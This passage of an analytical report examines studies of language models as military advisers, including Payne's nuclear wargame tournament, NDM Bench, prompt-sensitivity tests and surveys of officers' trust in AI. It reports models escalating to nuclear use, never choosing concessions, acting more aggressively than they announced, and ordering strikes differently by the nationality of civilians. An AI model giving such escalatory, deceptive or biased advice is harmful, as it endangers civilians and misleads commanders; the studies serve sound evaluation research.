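The models chose from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, with all-out conventional war at 100 and a tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike at 450, but gave the models only verbal descriptions. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was unintended.

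| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average error in forecasting the opponent's action | 85 points | 149 points | 97 points |
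| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Press coverage has attached 95 percent to two different findings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne's statement that nuclear use was "near-universal". Payne's paper contains both figures, and they are compatible. Both sides at least signaled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent, and at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 20 games. The rates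 of tactical use for individual models are lower because one side could reach that level without the other.

Payne's count of tactical nuclear use can include threats, though. It covers every option from 450 upward, and two of these, at 850 and 950, only threaten a strategic attack. A model that jumped from conventional war to threatening cities would therefore count as a user of tactical weapons even if it had fired none. The overcount is probably small, because Payne reports only three cases in which such a threat lacked the full effect that prior nuclear use would have given it.

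Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating option they did choose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time. The absence of concessions may matter more for advice than the nuclear counts do, since a leader looking for a way out of a crisis needs to see face-saving concessions among the options. But the rules discouraged concessions. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game, so the models may simply have been playing well.

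GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. On the last turn of one game, its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A tool that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might therefore recommend drastic action when time is short.

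Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. In one scenario, the instructions warned that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they said that "all options must be considered" if the nation would otherwise be destroyed. Researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline to isolate the effect of time pressure.

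The forecasts matter most to a commander who wants to know what the adversary will do next. Payne's main text attributes the average errors of 85, 149 and 97 points to open-ended games, but an appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament, so they can't show whether deadlines made forecasting harder. All-out conventional war and moving tactical nuclear weapons to the front are 75 points apart, so a forecast with even Claude's average error could confuse the two. The lower steps of the ladder are so close together that a forecast of artillery exchanges at the border would be within 50 points even if the opponent launched an all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 also had a consistent bias toward underestimating its opponents' aggression, by 43 points on average.

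Describing their own weaknesses did not make the models more careful. In the game against its copy, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could recognize uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions, and its predictions did not improve. An officer who reads such a caveat beside a recommendation could easily assume that the recommendation already accounts for it, which would have been wrong in these games.

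### What a game between models can show

Payne's models were trying to win against other models, and no person reviewed their choices before they took effect. Claude's 85-point error therefore measures how well it predicted other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than a foreign president. A game without people also lacks the data that wargames normally produce. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie point out in War on the Rocks in 2026 that those data are about people, whose professional beliefs and attitudes to risk may never come up in an interview.

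The result also depends on what the players are trying to achieve. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, with AI players who set their own goals. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

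In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that games between models offer "limited insights" into real escalation. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete conflicts, including an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the regional conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with people, but the match is weaker evidence because the model had been given lessons from human wargames.

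Payne's findings are still relevant to AI that advises people, because a real staff would also give a system a goal and a deadline. If League and Dawson are right about goals, an officer who asks for options to "settle the dispute on our terms" may get more dangerous options than one who asks how to end the crisis, and not notice that the phrasing made the difference. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) sensibly argues that open-ended wargames are useful as stress tests of AI advisers because they can expose failures, but that passing one does not establish that a system is safe to use. Payne's tournament shows some ways in which a model's judgment can fail, but not how often it would fail when advising a real cabinet.

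### From early wargames to benchmarks

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found considerable agreement, but the differences were significant enough that they urged policymakers to be cautious about following AI recommendations. Later, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

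The largest test so far measures that inconsistency directly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built it with the company Scale AI, which announced it on December 3, 2026, in *Introducing NDM Bench*. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The escalation scenarios offer five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

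The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their escalation answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Payne's study, which also tested GPT-5.2, appears to show far less restraint, but it counted games, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A 2 percent chance per decision would grow to 33 percent over 20 independent decisions. The benchmark also has no opponent, no territory to win and no history of provocation.

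The five runs often disagreed, which is the more troubling result for a staff deciding how far to rely on such advice. All five gave the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in at least one run and something milder in another. An officer who asks only once would have no way to tell that the next run might contradict the answer.

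Some of the disagreement comes from how Jensen and colleagues ran the models. They reshuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. A vendor could reduce that randomness, which would make the tool look more dependable without improving its advice. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

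The models' answers also changed with the country they advised. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since nuclear doctrines differ and some states threaten early use. An earlier, broader foreign policy benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI also found that models differed widely and were sensitive to the country they advised.

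The nuclear benchmark has no correct answers and no human scores, so it can't show whether an experienced adviser would be more consistent than the models. A fixed list of options also leaves out things a good adviser might suggest, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time.

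*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people, though only with groups of students. The models and students received the same briefings and options in four simulations, including a crisis over Taiwan and a dispute over Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. That is about the same as the 17 to 33 percent expected from random choice, since each decision offered three to six options.

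The low agreement with the students suggests that a model's answers at the start of a crisis are a poor guide to its later answers. It doesn't prove that the models gave bad advice, because the students weren't necessarily right. The models also chose more severe actions in the second round, while their explanations across the simulations emphasized stability, coordination and reducing risk. A reader who judged the advice by its tone could miss the escalation.

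*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why better evidence is so scarce. Strategic forecasts are hard to score, and leaders often pursue several conflicting goals, so people can disagree about what counts as success. Governments and vendors also have reasons to keep their test results secret. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy.

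### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in a prompt can alter an AI model's advice on whether to launch a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. In a version where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In a version where its side was already winning, it did so in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

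A further test in the winning version suggests that the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent wrote the prompt in English and didn't specify a language for the reasoning, Claude launched 40 percent of the time. With the same English prompt, it launched 37 percent of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent when told to reason in English, although the instruction to use English said nothing about strategy.

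Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A launch always won the game, and the other side could not retaliate. The percentages therefore do not show what a model would advise a government. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language, so they were more consistent than Claude but hardly safer.

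Newer models show similar effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Prompts that emphasized coercion made all eight escalate more, and prompts that emphasized law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. Military staff could therefore get more aggressive options if they paste a threatening speech into the prompt than if they paste in a treaty.

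A model's decision can also depend on the nationality of the people at risk. Fitoussi (2026) ran a small test of late-2026 models and published it on a personal blog as *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. The model led a country that could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against the United States.

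The samples are small, and Fitoussi did not find the pattern in Claude Opus 5.5. But military staffs often have someone play the enemy to test a plan. If they gave that job to a model that would never strike Americans, the exercise would understate the danger to American forces, even if the model's reasoning sounded convincing.

A system may also accept a premise because the user has stated it. In one scenario, Payne told the players that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Claude began one game by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, noting significant gaps in the intelligence. In another, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn because the "window for preemptive action is closing". The two games don't isolate the effect of the premise, since the opponents differed and Gemini was also reacting to repeated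 nuclear warnings. A better test would give a model the same evidence several times, with the user stating opposite opinions about it. If the advice changed with the opinion, a commander who already expected an attack could mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

An adversary can also shape the input to an AI system. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle range, which included nuclear threats and tactical nuclear use, its actions exceeded its announced intentions 70 percent of the time. Payne found that its opponents did not adapt, even though they could see a record of its recent announcements and actions.

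In another game, Gemini made a similar mistake about GPT-5.2, which had mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional mobilization on the next turn, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into an all-out attack. Gemini had an accurate record of what its opponent had said and done. Intelligence in a real crisis is seldom so complete, and a deceptive adversary would try to corrupt it.

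### Whether stated confidence helps

A commander could still make good use of an unreliable AI adviser if it expressed less confidence when it was likely to be wrong. League and Dawson write that language models routinely present their answers with high confidence even though they sometimes invent facts, particularly in long tasks. This observation is not a calibration test, which would compare many confidence ratings with outcomes. Payne's models rated their confidence in each forecast, but the paper's table of forecasting errors does not separate high-confidence forecasts from low-confidence ones. Comparing the errors in the two groups would show whether the ratings indicated accuracy, at least for forecasts of other models' behavior.

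Asking a model the same question several times is an easy but partial check on its advice. If five answers range from restraint to a nuclear threat, staff have good reason to distrust any one of them. Five identical answers are a much weaker reason for trust, because one mistaken assumption could produce them all.

Quizzes on factual knowledge also measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. A model that guesses often is a poor choice for summarizing intelligence, because it may fill gaps in the reports with invented details. But a low guessing rate is weak evidence that the model can judge an adversary's intentions. Quiz questions have settled answers that someone has usually written down, whereas an adversary's leader may not have decided what to do and can still change course after deciding. A model could admit that it doesn't know the range of an obscure missile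 and still give a confident, baseless estimate of whether the missile's owner plans to fire it.

Pozniak and Sania recommend breaking foreign-policy work into smaller tasks that evaluators can test, and having people combine the results. For example, scoring hundreds of an AI system's forecasts about whether named units will leave their garrisons would show commanders how reliably it makes such predictions, but not how reliably it explains why the units moved.

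## What makes senior officers say they trust AI?

Senior American officers say they trust military AI more when it is precise, leaves people some control and operates under outside rules, and much less when its use kills many civilians. The main evidence comes from one experiment, described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). In October 2023 Lushenko, now a professor at the U.S. Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from these classes. The respondents were therefore similar to the people who would brief a president in a crisis, but the survey asked them about a large war that had already begun.

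### How the experiment worked

To study officers' trust in AI, Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate a series of imaginary options, each a random mix of features. If a researcher asked officers directly whether they trust AI, one might think of a chatbot and another of an armed drone. Asking for their reasons helps only a little, because people often can't tell which consideration influenced them.

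The officers read about a war in which U.S. Army forces adopt "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary." A description of the technology followed, with nine attributes that varied at random:

- whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
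- its contribution to the mission
- whether it was under international, American or no regulation
- which other country had adopted it

Each officer rated nine such descriptions from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The estimated effect of precision is the difference between the average rating of descriptions that mentioned maximum precision and the average rating of those that mentioned moderate precision. The other eight attributes varied at random in both groups, so their influence should roughly cancel out. The averages were 0.70 and 0.59, so maximum precision added 0.11 to stated trust. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect.

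*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the same survey, reports over 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers. Lushenko calls this a convenience sample that does not represent the American military as a whole. That many ratings allow fairly precise averages, but they come from only about 100 people at two colleges. Lushenko showed the officers one scenario both before and after the nine main ones, and their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time, which suggests they answered with some care.

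### What moved the ratings

| Change in the description | Change in stated trust (0 to 1) | Change on the original 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
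| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect. The average rating was 0.47 when casualties were highest, which implies about 0.78 when they were lowest. On the original scale, the average fell from about 4.1, slightly above "trust", to 2.9, just below the midpoint. Lushenko describes such effects as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings, so the 0.31 drop doesn't mean that 31 percent fewer of them trusted the system.

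Most of the trust averages Lushenko reports for these officers lie between 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of the midpoint, even though he concluded in 2024 that they questioned the merits of working with AI. Even the worst civilian toll brought the average only slightly below the midpoint, perhaps because in some of those descriptions the AI also saved many soldiers. One officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American troops.

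The officers preferred systems under shared control. They gave these systems an average trust score of 0.68, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and they also marked down systems that people operated manually. Trust also depended on a system's purpose, and combining full autonomy with strikes lowered it by 0.12. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

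Lushenko emphasizes international regulation, but his results give little reason to prefer it to American regulation. Average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference well within the margin of error. The officers seem to have wanted some regulation rather than none. Lushenko also reports that officers who favored congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, by 0.14. Because the officers already held this opinion and the experiment did not vary it, the result can't show that a vote in Congress would raise anyone's trust. It also met only a loose standard of statistical significance.

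Neither the platform nor which other country had adopted the technology had a clear effect on officers' trust. When the adopter was a rival, officers may have reacted in opposite ways that cancelled out in the average. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident if an adversary had the technology, and one reasoned that China might have developed countermeasures along with it. Others may have thought that a rival's interest proved the technology worked. With about 100 respondents, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

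### From the battlefield to the war room

The 2026 article presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic-level decisions. In 2024, Lushenko had presented the same survey as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield, which fits the scenario better. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to the special issue that includes his article, calls for research that looks beyond weapons and targeting to the earlier decision about whether to fight. Lushenko's officers read about an army already at war, and the description did not require them to judge an adversary's intentions or a government's next move.

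Some of the attributes would barely apply to a cabinet, since a minister has little reason to care whether forecasting software belongs to the ground or the air domain. Decision-support systems all leave the decision to a person, so the penalty for full autonomy is little help in predicting which of them officers would trust more. Intelligence collection, which averaged 0.68, is the listed purpose closest to war-room work, but it differs from estimating intentions.

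The largest effect is also the hardest to apply, because Lushenko told the officers how many civilians the technology's use had harmed, while a commander deciding whether to follow a recommendation would have at most an estimate. Part of the 0.31 effect is also probably moral disapproval of the outcome. If a system predicts that a strike will kill 200 civilians, the commander approves it and 200 die, the system has performed as expected, which is how Lushenko defines trustworthy performance. An officer who reads about the deaths afterward may well still give the system a low rating.

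Precision and regulation are more useful for the war room because a commander could know about both before acting. But the survey described how precise the AI was, so the officers did not have to ask who had measured its precision, on what task, or whether the conditions resembled a crisis.

Lushenko writes that a "tightly calibrated set" of considerations shapes the officers' trust, meaning that their ratings depended on particular features. The systems were imaginary, so he had no measure of their reliability, and the experiment can't show whether the officers trusted them too much or too little. Regulation might improve reliability if it required stricter testing, but the description didn't say that it did. An officer could therefore become more confident because of the word "international" without any change in the software.

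In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Lushenko and Sparrow, the philosopher Henschke distinguishes whether people trust something from whether it deserves their trust. In a future experiment, researchers could come closer to measuring both by varying which parts of a real system's test record officers see and asking them how often they expect the system to be right.

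Lushenko argues that his results can be applied at higher levels because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategic aims such as deterring an enemy or ending a war, so they may judge AI by similar considerations at every level. They may well care about accuracy and human control both on the battlefield and in the war room. He also cites evidence that military personnel think about a technology's design and consequences before they accept it. Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) is part of that evidence, cited for the point that they distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If they do, their ratings of battlefield AI are a doubtful guide to how much they would trust a system advising on war.

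Lushenko also says that senior British officers draw on similar factors when they consider AI for tactical and strategic decisions. He cites *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), which is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's physical or mental performance beyond normal limits. Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and human dignity. Some of the principles, including accountability and respect for international law, overlap with Lushenko's concerns. But soldiers' views on consent to a performance-enhancing drug, for example, are weak evidence of whether they would trust an AI's forecast of war.

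Lushenko (2023) describes a more direct test in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. This separate experiment, also run in October 2023 at the same two colleges, varied the level of decision. Some officers read about AI for tactical decisions and others about AI for strategic ones, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a version that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with that group, trust was 18.8 percent lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower for strategic AI under human oversight. The 10.5 percent figure is more relevant to decision support but less certain, because the effect was significant in only one of Lushenko's two statistical tests.

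These results suggest that the averages from the conjoint experiment may be too high for a war room. They don't refute Lushenko's argument, since the same features could matter at both levels even if officers start with less trust at one of them. He acknowledges the dispute and suggests that researchers who doubt the link repeat his survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

He lists other limits. Some of the random combinations were unrealistic, such as a communications relay that caused civilian casualties. The survey captured opinions at one moment and did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The officers also risked nothing by giving a rating, and a rating doesn't measure reliance.

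### Supporting a system without trusting it

In the experiment that varied the level of decision, Lushenko also asked officers whether they supported the technology, and their support sometimes differed from their trust. The gap was clearest for AI that makes tactical decisions under machine oversight, in effect directing soldiers in combat. Support for it was about 6.5 percent above the baseline group's, and significantly higher than the officers' trust in it.

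Lushenko suspects that officers feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare that goes against their preferences. On the podcast he said senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders present AI as decisive against a strong adversary. That pressure may also affect survey answers. In the 2026 article he warns that professed trust can be partly a performance, since commanders set the norms their subordinates follow.

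A less troubling explanation is that officers may reasonably support fielding a system they expect to make mistakes, if the alternative is slower or if the armed forces can learn its weaknesses only by using it. A general might want a forecasting tool on the staff's screens and still refuse to move a brigade on the basis of its forecasts. Ratings of support and trust don't show whether an officer is making this kind of judgment or obeying.

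The gap between support and trust also did not appear for strategic AI under machine oversight, the case where it would matter most for a decision on war. Support there fell by 18.3 percent, almost exactly as much as trust did. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that officers would endorse strategic AI they distrusted. But it gives a minister who is told that "the military supports this system" good reason to ask separately whether officers want the software and whether they expect it to be right about the adversary's next move.

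### Cadets, other countries and political leaders

Junior staff may do most of the work with the software at a headquarters. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 American officer cadets. According to Lushenko, the cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. If this difference carried over to a headquarters, a young analyst could pass along a forecast that a colonel would have questioned. But cadets are less experienced than colonels as well as younger, and they may grow more cautious as they gain experience.

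The best evidence from outside the United States is Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed students on the Finnish general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025 and received 134 responses, a response rate of 69 percent. Most comparable officers had served for 10 to 15 years. One of the survey questions was whether officers could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared view of where forces are and what they are doing. This is closer to war-room work than anything in Lushenko's scenario.

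Many respondents said they could trust a picture of the situation made by AI if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they understood. Some thought it would often be better than one made by people, though they still wanted a person to help interpret it. Others trusted the technology only to a limited degree for now. These conditions are closer to calibrated trust than a preference for regulation is, because they tie confidence to demonstrated performance. However, respondents were judging an imagined system. Turunen and Keinonen also told them to assume that no law prevented its use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which may have made it easier to agree.

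The Finnish answers changed over the two years. By autumn 2025 most respondents opposed limiting AI to routine data collection and wanted the armed forces to use it as widely as possible, arguing that limits would give an adversary an advantage. Part of the shift may be due to different students taking the course, but it is still a reason not to treat Lushenko's 2023 results as current. The officers he surveyed answered less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and two years before the Pentagon opened its own chatbot site to the whole workforce. Since then, their trust may have risen with familiarity or fallen as they saw the software make mistakes.

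The Finnish concern about adversaries seems to conflict with Lushenko's finding that a rival's adoption made no clear difference. Both could be true if competition makes officers more willing to use AI without making them more confident that it works. But in Lushenko's other experiment, officers who thought that foreign adoption compelled the United States to follow also tended to trust AI more. They already held that belief, so it may not have caused their trust.

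Other foreign evidence is less relevant. Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a 2019 survey of Australian officer cadets, but the survey covered autonomous weapons rather than AI advice.

There is even less evidence about political leaders. Researchers have asked British members of Parliament how credible they find nuclear threats backed by an automated launch system. But a politician may believe such a threat because the leader who made it can no longer back down, without having any confidence in the machine's judgment or wanting its advice on whether to go to war.

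## Do military personnel rely on AI too much or too little?

Experiments have not shown that military personnel generally rely on AI too much or too little. West Point cadets seldom changed a correct answer to a wrong one on an AI's advice, and Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from software than from human officers. But in a simulated nuclear crisis, people who had seen an AI judge four situations correctly before it advised an unwarranted strike were more than three times as likely to launch one as people who had no AI. Few participants in that experiment had any military background.

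These experiments recorded what people did with advice, whereas the surveys measured officers' trust. The experiments' results conflict less than they first appear to, because they used different tasks and compared AI advice with different alternatives.

### When people know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing or a lot about it. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and France. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

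Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep their answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn told them either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

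People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a middling background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The measure of background combined a short quiz, general familiarity with AI, and experience of using AI or writing code. When people were grouped by familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 percent to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent. Horowitz and Kahn explain the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

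Switching doesn't necessarily show automation bias, however, because the advice was right or wrong at random and some of those who switched were correcting a mistake. The curve alone can't show whether people in the middle made more errors. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on this for people who did poorly during practice. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of the switches that changed whether an answer was right were corrections, so taking the AI's advice helped about as often as it hurt. Among those with the most, nearly 70 percent were corrections. That suggests people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad, which is more useful than just following less of it.

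The high end of the curve is also less certain than the middle, because the fall to 16 percent depends on a small group of unusually well-informed people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters scored less than about a third of the maximum on the overall index.

People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. But skill did not make people harder for a trained person to persuade. The most skilled still switched about 24 percent of the time when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst.

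### Cadets against civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same aircraft task to cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of credit, and 236 finished. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

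The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592).

Those percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because about half the trials in each total had correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, cadets made 20 errors in roughly 258 trials (7.8 percent) and civilians made 143 in roughly 796 (18.0 percent). Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only these trials, adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. It gave similar rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The estimate for cadets is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 12.1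 percent.

Even the higher pair includes trials in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. A commander would probably care more about how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 10 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the civilians'. This is a rough estimate, since the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures don't exaggerate the gap between the groups.

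The practice scores also raise the possibility that some of the cadets' advantage reflects skill or effort rather than resistance to bad AI advice. A score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

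Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms. These figures don't support a conclusion about aversion, because the rejections must include many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed. Cadets received correct advice in only about 258 trials, and 229 of those are counted as rejections. Cadets who were right more often than not can't have disagreed with correct advice that often.

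Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people may keep their answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the AI. A fair test of aversion would count only the trials in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right. Without that figure, it is unclear how the cadets' aversion compared with the civilians'.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description of testing made little difference to the comparable civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the "tested" advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability, and a vendor's unsupported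 claim might have influenced them just as much.

West Point's training may explain why the cadets made fewer errors, but the comparison can't establish that because the two groups differed in other ways. The academy selects its students, 72 percent of the cadets were men compared with 43 percent of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians also answered three years earlier, in the year that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because recognizing an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. They are right about the task, but three years of using chatbots could well have changed how much weight people gave to an adviser called an "AI algorithm".

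The data also do not show that knowing about AI protected the cadets from errors. They scored much higher than the civilians on AI background, but AI background did not significantly predict errors in the regression, and the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for it.

### Approving strikes on AI intelligence

The largest experiment on military personnel found the opposite of the rubber-stamping that critics of AI targeting fear. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), built a close replica of a military targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In the University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making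 in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts.

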